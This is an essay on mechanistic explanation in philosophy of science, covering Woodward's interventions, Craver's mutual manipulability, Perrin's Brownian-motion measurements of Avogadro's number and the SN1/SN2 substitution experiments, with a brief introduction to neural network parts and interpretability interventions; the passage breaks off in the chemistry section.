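# Mechanistic explanation in the sciences and the search for mechanisms in neural networks

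## What a mechanism is and what it means to intervene on one

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system that produce a phenomenon, what each part does, and how the parts fit together. For example, we can explain how blood circulates by describing the chambers and valves of the heart. Biologists, physicians and engineers routinely explain things this way, as do many chemists and some physicists. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to do the same for neural networks, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, and nobody designed their inner workings by hand.

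The appeal of mechanistic explanation is largely practical. Someone who knows which part does what can repair or alter the system, predict how it will behave in untried conditions, and give other people something definite to check. The idea goes back at least to the seventeenth century, when Descartes and Boyle hoped to explain all change by matter pushing on matter. The philosophers who revived mechanism in the late twentieth century, many of them at Chicago or Pittsburgh, dropped the requirement that all change come from pushing and worked from case studies of modern biology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) recounts.

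### Parts, activities and arrangement

Most later writers start from the definition in Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), which describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting state to a finishing one. One of their examples is the synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to the next. The sending cell releases neurotransmitters, small signalling molecules, which drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the receiving cell, changing its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. The mechanism also depends on how these are organized. The cells have to lie close enough for the molecules to get across, and the steps have to happen in the right order and at the right speed.

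Machamer and colleagues insist that mechanisms include activities, because a list of parts explains nothing by itself. They point out that pneumonia is cured by what penicillin does, not by penicillin as such. They picture a mechanism as A → B → C, where the arrows represent activities and contain the explanatory content. If nobody can name the activity an arrow represents, the explanation has a gap, which gives researchers a fairly concrete idea of what to look for next.

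Other definitions differ mostly in emphasis. In 1996, Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through parts interacting according to direct causal laws. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, define it as "a structure performing a function" in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Many philosophers have since settled on a minimal version, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and arrangement together produce a phenomenon. This version drops the word "regular", so a mechanism may work only once, and "function", so it need not serve any purpose. It still excludes correlations, the periodic table and jigsaw puzzles, whose pieces have an arrangement but do nothing.

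### The contrast with general laws

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers instead accepted Carl Hempel's covering-law model, on which explaining an event means deriving it from a general law together with the circumstances. But we can sometimes derive a cause from an effect that does not explain it, as when we derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow. A true generalisation can also cover a case without explaining it. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, recalls the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. Men who take the pills do not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

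Cells that burn food with oxygen store the energy in a molecule called ATP, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen consider the rule that oxygen consumed and ATP produced stand in a ratio of one to three. This rule only restates what a biologist wants explained, even if one calls it a law. The ratio holds because the main ATP-forming step happens three times in the chain of reactions that ends in water. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that combined "mechanism" with "protein synthesis" and none that combined "law" with it. These counts show which word biologists use, but they are weak evidence about what explanation is.

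Laws can still be useful. Ohm's law describes part of what happens in nerve signalling, as Machamer and colleagues note, though no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) proposed a looser standard that fits both cases. A generalisation can explain if it is *invariant*, meaning that it would still hold when an outside influence changes the quantities in it. It may have exceptions and hold only within limits. A rule about how a protein channel responds to voltage fails once heat destroys the protein, but it can still explain what happens in a living nerve. Applying this standard requires saying which ways of changing a quantity count.

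### The barometer and the storm

Suppose that in some region air pressure is the only cause of storms and also the only cause of the reading on a certain barometer. The reading and the weather change together, so someone who did not know why might wonder whether the needle causes the storms. To find out, an experimenter has to change the reading and watch the weather. If the experimenter lowers the reading by lowering the air pressure, a storm may well follow, but this would not show that the needle caused it. Woodward instead proposes letting a random number generator choose "high" or "low", moving the needle to that setting, and nailing it in place. Over many repetitions the settings are unrelated to the air pressure, and the correlation between needle and storms disappears, which shows that moving the needle does not change the weather.

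An *intervention*, in this sense, changes one part of a system from outside in such a way that an observer can trace any effect to that part. Let X be the quantity that the intervention changes and Y the one that might depend on it. Woodward sets four conditions:

- The intervention alters X, and nothing else accounts for the alteration.
- The hypothesis under test predicts that Y will differ once X does.
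- The intervention affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all, and it leaves the way Y depends on its other causes as it was. Whatever brought the intervention about must not reach Y by some other road either.
- The intervention does not go along with other causes of Y, apart from those that lie on the route through X.

A drug trial shows why the conditions matter. If doctors give the drug to the healthier patients, treatment is correlated with another cause of recovery and the comparison misleads. If patients recover because knowing they are in the treatment group makes them hopeful, giving the drug has affected recovery by a route that bypasses the drug itself. But if the drug works by killing a bacterium, the bacterium's death is also a cause of recovery, and it does not bias the comparison because it lies on the path from drug to recovery.

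The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for the difference between seeing a value and setting it. P(storm | reading = low) is the probability of a storm given that someone observes a low reading, which in the example is higher than the ordinary probability of a storm. P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the probability of a storm when someone sets the reading low, and it equals the ordinary probability. The causal effect of X on Y is then the difference in Y's value when an intervention sets X to one value rather than another, in the same background circumstances.

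Interventions can also separate hypotheses that no amount of watching would separate. Take three quantities that obey

Y = 2X + U  and  Z = X + 3Y + V,

where U and V stand for outside influences. Putting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = 7X + W, with W = 3U + V. Someone who only records X, Y and Z will find exactly the same correlations whether Z really depends on Y or depends on X and W alone. Now let someone reach in and raise Y by one unit. If Z depends on Y, it goes up by three. If it does not, it stays where it was.

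Critics have long complained that this account defines causes in terms of causes, since to intervene is already to cause a change. Woodward agrees that the account is circular but denies that it is viciously so. Deciding whether the nail through the barometer counts as an intervention requires knowing something about nails, needles and air pressure, but not whether the needle affects storms. Any natural process that meets the conditions also counts as an intervention, even if no human is involved, which is roughly what scientists mean by a natural experiment.

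Another worry is that interventions identify causes, and a mechanism is more than a set of causes. Cartwright uses the example of a toaster in *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*. Pressing the lever lowers the rack, the lowered rack closes a circuit, the current switches on the heating element, and the heat expands a metal strip that triggers the rack's release. One could write an equation for each step and confirm it by intervention, but the equations would still leave out the facts about the components and their arrangement that make them true. Cartwright grants that a modeller could include those facts in the definitions of the variables, but thinks that doing so tends to obscure them.

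### Which parts belong

Every system contains things that don't contribute to what it does. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines a nerve cell whose membrane vibrates slightly every time neurotransmitter reaches it, with no effect on anything that happens later. The vibration happens inside the cell and at the right time, but it doesn't help pass on the signal, just as a barometer's needle moves before a storm without causing it.

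In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver, one of the three who wrote the 2000 definition, proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, which he called *mutual manipulability*. A part passes if it lies within the system, some intervention on it changes the behaviour of the whole, and some intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes the part. For example, the calcium channels at the far end of a nerve cell pass the test, because blocking them stops the cell from releasing neurotransmitter, and activating the cell by applying neurotransmitter to its receiving end opens them. The vibrating membrane fails because damping the vibration would not affect the release. Craver offered the test only as a sufficient condition, so a part that passes belongs to the mechanism, but he also discusses parts that seem to belong and do not pass.

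The objection to this is that any change to a whole is at the same moment a change to some of its parts, whereas an intervention in Woodward's sense has to affect Y only by way of X. For example, nobody can make a heart pump harder while leaving its chambers as they were, because the contraction of the chambers is part of the pumping. The change therefore cannot reach the parts *through* the whole, as a push on one domino reaches the next. Critics call such interventions "fat-handed" because they change several things at once. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, summarizes the objection as a charge of inconsistency, because Craver took his test from a theory of causation and the relation between a whole and its parts is not supposed to be causal.

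Craver's book already contained part of the answer. It describes intervening on the whole as setting its inputs so that it does the thing of interest. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, go further and separate how experimenters find out that something is a component from what being a component is. They propose that a component is something that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. On this view, the experiments involve ordinary causation, and nobody has to act on the whole itself to change a part. For example, applying neurotransmitter causes the calcium channels to open, and their opening causes the release.

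Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, dispute the defenders' claim that this repair keeps the spirit of the old test while removing its confusions. They prefer to start from the fact that caused the trouble, which is that nobody can break the tie between the parts and the whole. On their "No De-Coupling" account, as Şerban and Holm describe it in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, one concludes that the parts make up the whole because this best explains why the tie can't be broken. The dispute continues, but it is mostly about what relation the experiments establish. Researchers still collect their evidence by setting a system's input and watching a part, and by changing the part and watching the output.

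### Reasons to think a part is real

Many of these parts are too small to see, and scientists might have invented them to explain their readings. In 1983 the philosopher Ian Hacking gave an argument that remains popular with experimenters. A physicist had told him about changing the electric charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray [them] then they are real" (quoted in Franklin-Hall). He reasoned that someone who only postulates electrons to explain a measurement may be wrong about them, but someone who routinely uses them to produce effects in *something else* would keep failing if nothing there did what electrons are supposed to do. The argument supports belief in the entity even if much of the theory about it is wrong.

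Another reason is independent verification, which means confirmation by other people, or by methods whose errors have different sources. Suppose each of two methods gives a spurious result one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both go wrong together about one time in a hundred, and they agree on the same wrong answer less often than that. If both rely on the same contaminated sample, they can fail together one time in ten, and running both hardly helps. Hacking's example was a set of dark spots that the electron microscope showed in blood platelets, which the preparation of the specimen might have produced. A fluorescence microscope, which depends on quite different physics, showed spots in the same places, and two unrelated faults would be unlikely to produce the same pattern. Other laboratories that repeat the work with the same instrument catch mistakes and fraud, but not a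 flaw in the instrument.

Craver says that experimenters should be able to manipulate a component so as to change something else, and that the component should be "detectable with a variety of causally and theoretically independent devices". Meeting both criteria gives us good reason to think that the component exists, but it does not show that an explanation should mention it.

### How fine a description?

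Franklin-Hall makes this point with four descriptions of a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter when neurotransmitter reaches it. The first, the textbook description, includes receptors, channels, ions and membranes. The second adds the membrane's idle vibration to the chain of events. The third divides the cell into four consecutive quarters, where a change in each quarter changes the next. The fourth describes every atom. All four have organised parts that change in a lawlike way from input to output, but only the textbook description looks like a good explanation.

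Craver's test does not rule out the quarter-neurons as components. Changing how one quarter-neuron responds changes the cell's output, and stimulating the cell makes every quarter-neuron respond. Scientists can also manipulate a quarter-neuron to affect other things, and ordinary instruments detect its properties as well as they detect a channel's. Franklin-Hall observes that an electron micrograph records density, and that the scientist supplies the division into components. Advice to describe a system "one level down" does not help either, because identifying that level requires already knowing which parts are the components. Franklin-Hall concludes that mechanists have labelled the distinctions they need without filling them in, which is a milder criticism than saying that their framework is wrong.

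Others object that mechanists ask for too much detail. Hochstein reports the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's argument that some models in neuroscience explain *because* they leave out mechanistic detail. If many differently built circuits perform the same computation because it is the most efficient one for the task, then describing any one circuit does not explain why they all perform it. Another worry is that the concept of a mechanism becomes trivial, since everything may seem to count as one once mechanists allow parts that spread across a whole brain and change with context.

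Mechanists have several answers, which do not all agree. Craver and David Kaplan say they never asked for detail for its own sake, only that an explanation include *some* of the relevant detail about what goes on inside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how much detail is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe a cascade of explanations, each suited to its own level, in which lower-level explanations do not replace higher-level ones. Hochstein thinks much of the quarrel comes from confusing a mechanism with a model of it, and both with the explanation someone gives. A simplified model can be the best one for its purpose, but telling when it applies requires knowledge of the underlying mechanism, since a computation that is efficient in one circuit may be wasteful in another. Hochstein calls the worry about triviality "largely overblown".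 Nearly everything in nature changes over time, but that does not mean any set of equations will describe any change.

These replies answer the charge about detail well enough, but they do less to answer the one about quarter-neurons. The most promising objection to dividing a neuron into quarters is that the division is useless to anyone who wants to change the cell in a particular way, because it doesn't help predict what a drug that blocks calcium channels will do. That is a real reason to prefer the textbook parts, but it makes the right parts depend on which interventions people care about. Franklin-Hall wanted a principle that goes deeper than the habits of working scientists, and nobody seems to have supplied one.

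### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The *input* might be the brightness of each dot in a photograph, or a stretch of text in numerical code. The numbers pass through a series of *layers*, each made of many simple units called *neurons*, which only slightly resemble nerve cells. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. In symbols, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the rule. The result, a, is the neuron's *activation* for that input, and it passes to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, perhaps a label for the photograph or a prediction of the next word. *Training*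 sets the weights. It usually starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs on many examples with the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay the same while the activations vary with the input. All these numbers are in a computer's memory, so a researcher with access to the network can read or overwrite any of them, for instance by removing a neuron's contribution (ablation) or by copying in its activation from a run on a different input (activation patching).

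## Physics: Brownian motion and the reality of atoms

Physicists around 1900 could not observe atoms, even with a microscope, whereas researchers can inspect the numbers inside a neural network. Some respected scientists thought physics would do better without atoms. Most of this opposition ended within about ten years, largely because of experiments on specks of resin in water.

### Why some scientists held out

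Chemists had talked about atoms since 1808, when John Dalton used them to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* explains that a chemist could read the formula H₂O as a statement about combining weights, without mentioning atoms. Physicists had a bolder theory, the kinetic theory of gases, which attributes heat and pressure to molecules (atoms bound together) that fly about and collide. It made the unexpected but correct prediction that the viscosity of a gas, its resistance to flow, does not depend on its density.

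The kinetic theory also had two serious problems. The first concerned the ratio between the heat needed to warm a gas at constant pressure and at constant volume. The theory assumes that energy spreads equally over all the ways a molecule can move, which implies a ratio of 1.67 for smooth hard balls, but experiments gave about 1.4. Including the rotation of molecules could give the right ratio for some gases. However, the light that gases give off indicated that their molecules also vibrate, and including the vibrations made the prediction wrong again. The second problem was that colliding molecules obey laws that work equally well backwards in time, so the theory made it extremely unlikely, but not impossible, for heat to flow from a cold body to a hot one.

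Thermodynamics, the general science of heat and work, treated that flow as strictly impossible, and it was making rapid progress in chemistry without relying on atoms. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald took thermodynamics as the model for science and wanted to base physics on energy instead of atoms. Ernst Mach, a physicist and philosopher, thought that science should describe observations as economically as possible, and that atoms were at best a convenient fiction. Objections to unseen things only partly explain the dispute, though. Bas van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, points out that nobody could see Ostwald's energies either, and that critics challenged both camps to connect their quantities to measurements.

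The atomists could not give a reliable figure for the size of atoms. In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, the French physicist Jean Perrin (1926) remarked that if every atom became a thousand times smaller, the laws of chemistry would stay the same, because they involve only ratios of weights. Settling the matter required Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. One oxygen molecule therefore weighs 32/N grams. Estimates of N from the viscosity of gases ranged from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²² and relied on rough assumptions, such as that molecules are spheres.

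### Einstein's relation

Microscopic grains in a liquid jitter constantly. This is called Brownian motion, after the botanist Robert Brown, who studied it in 1827. Neighbouring grains move independently, which rules out currents in the liquid as the cause. In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out how far a grain should drift if molecules were colliding with it.

A grain changes direction too often for anyone to measure its speed, so Einstein used the net displacement, the straight line from where the grain starts to where it ends up. Suppose it takes many random steps along a line, each as likely to go left as right. When one squares the total, the products of different steps average to zero, and only the squares of the individual steps remain. The mean squared displacement therefore grows in proportion to time:

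⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt

Here x is the displacement along one axis, t is the time, and D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly the grains spread out.

To find D, imagine a column of liquid in which the grains have reached equilibrium, with more of them near the bottom. Let n be the number of grains per unit volume at some height, and G the rate at which n falls as one goes up. Gravity pulls on each grain with a force w, its weight minus its buoyancy. By Stokes's law, a ball of radius a in a liquid of viscosity η sinks at a speed of w/(6πηa). Gravity therefore carries nw/(6πηa) grains downward through each unit of area per second, while diffusion carries DG grains back up. In equilibrium the two flows are equal:

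DG = nw/(6πηa)

Einstein also assumed that a grain counts as one very large molecule. The grains then exert a pressure of nRT/N, just as a gas would, where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. In any thin slice of the column, the difference in this pressure between the bottom and the top has to hold up the grains in the slice:

(RT/N)G = nw

Dividing the first equation by the second removes n, w and G, and leaves

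D = RT/(6πηaN)

Water at 20 °C has a viscosity of about 0.001 pascal-seconds. With the modern value of N, 60.2 × 10²², D for a grain of radius 0.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in this water is about 0.43 square micrometres per second. After one second ⟨x²⟩ is 0.86 square micrometres, so the grain typically drifts about 0.9 micrometres. After a minute ⟨x²⟩ is sixty times larger, but the typical drift is only √60 times larger, or about 7 micrometres.

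Everything in the formula except N can be measured in a laboratory, so anyone who measures the drift can solve for N. If matter were continuous, N would be infinite and the grain would not drift.

### Perrin's grains

Perrin began in 1908 with the column of grains and studied their jittering later. The pressure equation implies that the grains should thin out with height as air does, by the same fraction for every equal rise. The density of oxygen at 0 °C halves every 5 kilometres. In one of Perrin's mixtures, the concentration of grains halved every 6 micrometres. On Einstein's assumption, each grain's effective weight was therefore roughly 800 million times that of an oxygen molecule, so the molecule's weight could be calculated from the grain's.

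This required grains of equal and known weight. Perrin dissolved gamboge, a yellow resin, in alcohol and added water, which made the resin separate out as tiny spheres of all sizes. He sorted them by size by repeatedly spinning the mixture in a centrifuge, where the larger spheres settle first. A kilogram of gamboge and several months of daily work yielded a few tenths of a gram of nearly equal grains, about three quarters of a micrometre across. When a drop dried on a slide, the grains lined up in rows, and the length of a row gave their diameter. To find their density, Perrin looked for a solution so dense that the centrifuge could no longer separate the grains from it.

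Perrin sealed a drop in a chamber a tenth of a millimetre deep and focused the microscope on one thin layer at a time, photographing each layer and counting the grains. He and his assistants varied the mass of the grains by a factor of 50, used two resins, replaced the water with sugar solution or glycerol, and ranged from −9 to +60 °C. In glycerol, grains of the resin mastic were lighter than the liquid and collected at the top. Avogadro's number, N, was the same each time, within experimental error. A grain that climbs against gravity also gains energy, apparently from the heat of the water. This contradicts the strict law of thermodynamics, on which one of the old objections to atoms rested.

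Klodian Coko recounts in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that three researchers had meanwhile tried to confirm Einstein's formula and failed. One of them, Victor Henri, filmed moving grains and concluded that the formula did not apply to them. Perrin at first suspected that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption, but colleagues persuaded him to try the formula on his own grains, whose size he knew exactly. He and his students marked a grain's position at the start and end of a fixed interval, often a minute, and repeated this about 3,000 times. In 1909 they announced N = 70.5 × 10²², exactly what the height counts had given.

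The two figures agreed more closely than the accuracy of the measurements justified. Both are 17 per cent above the modern value, and they came from the same grains, so an underestimate of the radius would have raised both. Perrin's student René Costantin later found that grains move more slowly near a wall, which had inflated one of Perrin's most careful tracking results, 69 × 10²². Measurements away from the walls gave 64 × 10²².

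In later series Perrin varied the size of the grains by a factor of 70,000, which must refer to volume, and the viscosity by a factor of 125. His values for Avogadro's number ranged from 55 × 10²² to 72 × 10²². He also tested Einstein's formula for how fast grains rotate, which Einstein had not expected anyone to check. He made spheres 13 micrometres across, followed small bubbles trapped inside them, and obtained 65 × 10²².

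### The same number from elsewhere

Perrin set these results beside values that other physicists had obtained from quite different phenomena:

| Phenomenon | N (in units of 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Grains at different heights, dilute mixture | 68 |
| Grains at different heights, concentrated mixture | 62 |
| Chance fluctuations in the density of grains | 60 |
| Drift of grains | 64 |
| Rotation of grains | 65 |
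| Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 75 |
| Blueness of the sky | 65 |
| Light scattered sideways by gases | 65 |
| Radiation from a hot black body | 64 |
| Charge of the electron | 61 |
| Radioactivity | 62–70 |

Some of these methods have little in common with observing grains in water. One uses the electron's charge. Releasing one gram of hydrogen from an acid takes about 96,500 coulombs of electricity. If each hydrogen atom carries the same small charge e, then the number of atoms in that gram, N, is 96,500 divided by e. Robert Millikan measured e on tiny charged droplets. Physicists also used radioactivity, counting helium atoms one by one as they formed a known mass of the gas.

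The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that this agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no molecules. As with the spots that two kinds of microscope showed in blood platelets, the most likely reason for the agreement is that all the methods depend on the same thing, in this case molecules. The results could easily have been different. If all the grains had sunk to the bottom, Perrin's formula would have given an infinite N, and if they had spread evenly, it would have given zero.

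A made-up example shows how strong the argument could be. Suppose that, if molecules did not exist, each method would be equally likely to give any of ten powers of ten. The chance that four further methods would all match the first would then be one in ten thousand. Someone who had thought there was a one in ten chance that molecules exist should, after seeing all five methods agree, be about 99.9 per cent sure that they do. Stathis Psillos has defended an argument of this form, which Chen and Hricko set out in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*. The argument works only if the starting probability is not very low, and Psillos thinks Perrin ensured this by ruling out other explanations of Brownian motion.

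The argument also needs the methods to be independent. Coko notes that researchers made most of the early determinations at about the same time and without knowing each other's results, so they could hardly have adjusted them to agree. The methods based on grains have too much in common to count as five independent methods, but those based on the electron's charge and on radioactivity do not share that common basis.

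### Did Perrin prove that atoms exist?

Van Fraassen accepts the measurements but denies that their main significance was to show that atoms exist. He argues that by 1908 Perrin and his colleagues already took particles for granted. The kinetic theory lacked what he calls *empirical grounding*, which requires that measurements can determine every significant quantity in a theory and that different ways of measuring the same quantity agree. The measurements may rely on the theory's own equations, and Perrin's did. Einstein's formula gives a value for N only if one already assumes that molecules are hitting the grain. Perrin himself pointed out that setting two expressions for N equal eliminates N and leaves only a relation between visible quantities. He also often modelled molecules as hard elastic balls, although there was already good evidence against that picture.

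Alan Chalmers replied in 2011 that one should identify which of a theory's claims an experiment tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that Perrin's results required only the theory's central assumptions, that molecules move randomly and that energy spreads equally, and did not depend on molecules being hard or round. Ostwald gave Perrin's results as his reason for coming to believe in molecules.

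Chalmers is right about the hard balls, since the formulas for the grains do not include the shape of a molecule. His argument is weaker on the assumption that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule hundreds of millions of times lighter. Perrin at first called this only plausible, and the grains varied in mass only fiftyfold, far less than the difference between a grain and a molecule. The best support for the assumption is that the calculation of N from the electron's charge does not use it and still gives a similar value.

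Although the measurements rely on the theory, van Fraassen himself says that they could have disagreed however tightly the theory was constructed. Anyone who thinks matter is continuous still has to explain why measurements on radium and on drifting resin particles give the same number. Van Fraassen can decline to answer, since he holds that science aims at theories that fit what we observe, but most scientists would want an explanation.

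Even so, the experiments did not confirm the whole kinetic theory. Energy does not always spread equally over a molecule's vibrations, and explaining why required quantum mechanics. Chen and Hricko conclude that Perrin justified belief in atoms and molecules only as discrete, countable particles, which seems about right.

Perrin reached this result without manipulating a single molecule. He changed the grains and the liquid, and the drift changed as Einstein's formula predicted. Heating the liquid speeds up its molecules, if it has any, but a sceptic could say that Perrin had only warmed the liquid. Hacking's argument from spraying electrons would therefore support belief only in the grains, which nobody doubted. The manipulations did count against rival causes of the motion. Some French physicists still suspected that electric forces between the liquid and the charged grains helped to drive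 it. If so, changing the resin or the liquid should have changed Perrin's value of N, and it did not.

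## Chemistry: how one atom replaces another in a molecule

Perrin showed that molecules exist and how many there are, but not what happens inside one when it reacts. A chemist can analyse what goes into a flask and what comes out, and can time the change, but the bonds break and form too quickly, and on too small a scale, to watch in an ordinary flask. A *reaction mechanism* describes which bonds break, which form, and in what order. IUPAC, which standardises chemical terms, requires a mechanism to fit the proportions in which the substances react, how the rate depends on their concentrations, and all other available data. Under its definition, several mechanisms may meet these requirements at once, all "not excluded by the evidence".

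Substitution, one of the reactions chemists have studied most closely, replaces one atom or group on a carbon atom with another. The incoming atom or group, called the *nucleophile*, supplies the pair of electrons for the new bond, and the *leaving group* keeps the pair from the old one.

### Two possible routes

In the 1930s Edward Hughes and Christopher Ingold, at University College London, proposed that substitution can happen in two ways, which they named SN2 and SN1. In SN2, the nucleophile attaches to the carbon as the leaving group departs, in one step. In SN1, the leaving group departs first, leaving a positively charged carbon, a *carbocation*, which the nucleophile then joins. The carbocation is an *intermediate*, which sits in an energy dip between two steps and lasts for a short time. SN2 has only a *transition state*, an arrangement at the top of an energy barrier that the atoms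 pass through without stopping.

The two routes predict different rates. If [RX] is the concentration of the starting molecule and [Nu] that of the nucleophile, then

SN2: rate = k[RX][Nu]

SN1: rate = k[RX]

where k is a constant for a given reaction, solvent and temperature. Doubling the nucleophile doubles the rate of an SN2 reaction. It does nothing for an SN1 reaction, because the slow step is the departure of the leaving group, and the nucleophile has no part in that. Rates can mislead, though. If the nucleophile is also the solvent, its concentration hardly changes, and an SN2 reaction looks like an SN1 reaction. Bunton (1995), in *C. K. Ingold. A chemical revolutionary*, recalls that Ingold took special care to separate the dependence on concentration, which one can measure, from the number of molecules taking part in a step, which one has to establish by other means.

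The routes also differ in how they affect a molecule's shape. Four different groups around a carbon atom can be arranged in two ways, which are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Each form rotates the plane of polarised light (light that vibrates in a single plane) by the same angle but in opposite directions, and an equal mixture does not rotate it at all. In SN2, the nucleophile approaches from the side opposite the leaving group, and the other three groups flip over like the ribs of an umbrella turning inside out, so the product has the inverted arrangement. In SN1, the carbocation is flat, so the nucleophile can join it on either face, and in the simplest case the reaction gives equal amounts of both forms.

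### The iodooctane experiment

Chemists had suspected for decades that some substitutions invert the spatial arrangement of atoms in a molecule. For example, 2-bromooctane with an optical rotation of −34.6° reacts with sodium hydroxide to give 2-octanol with a rotation of +9.9°. But different compounds with the same arrangement can rotate light in opposite directions, so the change of sign doesn't prove that the arrangement was inverted.

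Hughes, Juliusburger and colleagues (1935), in *Aliphatic substitution and the Walden inversion. Part I*, avoided the problem by replacing iodine with iodine. They mixed one mirror-image form of 2-iodooctane with sodium iodide. The product is the same compound as the starting material, so any loss of rotation means that some molecules have inverted. To tell the new iodine from the old, they used sodium iodide containing a radioactive isotope of iodine, which has nearly the same chemistry as ordinary iodine but an unstable nucleus. This was difficult in 1935. The isotope used in early work of this kind had a half-life of about 24 minutes (Hodgson, 1949, *Exchange of Radioiodine Between Inorganic and Organic Iodides*), and Bunton remembers that Ingold's laboratory had to work hard to prepare isotopes and build equipment to measure them.

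The University of Hamburg's *Nucleophilic Aliphatic Substitution Reactions* describes the experiment's two sets of measurements. For one, the chemists ran the reaction in a polarimeter, which measures optical rotation, and recorded how quickly the rotation fell. For the other, they stopped the reaction with ice water and shook the mixture with carbon tetrachloride, which drew out the iodooctane and left the sodium iodide in the water. They then used a Geiger counter to measure how much of the radioactive iodine had moved into the iodooctane.

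Suppose that 10 out of 100 molecules have exchanged their iodine once. Each inverted molecule cancels the rotation of one that has kept its form, so the three possible outcomes look quite different:

| Effect of each exchange | Original form | Mirror image | Rotation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inverts | 90 | 10 | 80% |
| Gives either form at random | 95 | 5 | 90% |
| Always keeps the form | 100 | 0 | 100% |

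The two pure forms of 2-iodooctane rotate the light by 38.5° in opposite directions, so these outcomes would leave rotations of 30.8°, about 34.7° and 38.5°.

As the reaction continues, some inverted molecules exchange again and turn back. Let k now be the rate at which any one molecule exchanges its iodine, f the share of exchanges that invert, and p the fraction of molecules in the mirror-image form. Then

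dp/dt = fk(1 − p) − fkp = fk(1 − 2p)

The rotation is proportional to 1 − 2p, which decays as e^(−2fkt), so it disappears at 2f times the rate of exchange. It disappears twice as fast as exchange occurs if every exchange inverts the molecule, equally fast if the outcome is random, and not at all if no exchange inverts it.

The rate constant for the loss of rotation, or *racemisation*, was 2.62 ± 0.03, and the constant for exchange was 1.36 ± 0.11, both in units of 10⁻³ litres per mole per second. Their ratio is 1.93, with an uncertainty of about 0.16, which is close to two and far from one. According to the University of Hamburg, the experiment unequivocally demonstrated complete inversion, but that is slightly too strong. The ratio makes f about 0.96 ± 0.08, so perhaps one exchange in ten could have kept the form undetected. Similar experiments with radioactive bromide on two other compounds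 also showed inversion.

### What a chemist can do with this

Knowing the mechanism lets chemists predict how a reaction will respond to a change. For instance, bulky groups near the carbon should obstruct a nucleophile coming from behind, but they should not much hinder a leaving group that departs by itself. Neopentyl halides, which have a large group next to the reacting carbon, fit this prediction well. Bunton reports that they react much more slowly than simple halides by SN2 but are not unusually slow in moist formic acid, which favours SN1. The mechanism also explains why the faster route gives a different product. The carbocation rearranges its skeleton before the nucleophile joins it, so a chemist who wants the original skeleton has to use the slower route or start from a different compound.

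The choice of solvent can matter even more. Hodgson gives relative rates for exchanging the bromine of butyl bromide with lithium bromide: 1 in ethylene glycol diacetate, 100 in acetone, and 18 in acetone with a tenth of water added. The last figure puzzled Hodgson because water should help the salt split into ions and so speed up a reaction that depends on them. But water also surrounds the ions and makes them less reactive, so adding it is a "fat-handed" intervention, meaning one that affects the reaction in more than one way. *Solvent-induced dual nucleophiles and the α-effect in the SN2 versus E2 competition* reports that moving a reaction from gas to water can change its rate by a factor of up to 10¹⁶. Water usually speeds up SN1 reactions because it stabilises the charged pieces as they separate.

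A better leaving group, one with a weaker bond to carbon, also speeds up substitution. However, it speeds up *elimination* about as much. In this competing reaction, the attacking ion removes a hydrogen atom and the molecule forms a double bond. According to *Understanding the SN2 Versus E2 Competition*, changing the leaving group therefore has little effect on the balance between the two reactions. Changing the solvent is a better way to favour substitution.

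Knowing the mechanism also lets chemists control which mirror-image form of a molecule they make, and the two forms can behave very differently in the body. One SN2 step inverts the arrangement, and a second restores it. Chemists could also conclude that the two compounds in the bromooctane reaction, which have opposite signs of rotation, really did have opposite arrangements.

### Eliminating rivals

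The iodooctane result shows that the main route is neither attack from the front, which would preserve the molecule's handedness, nor formation of a free carbocation, which iodide could attack equally from either face. It does not prove the rest of the SN2 picture.

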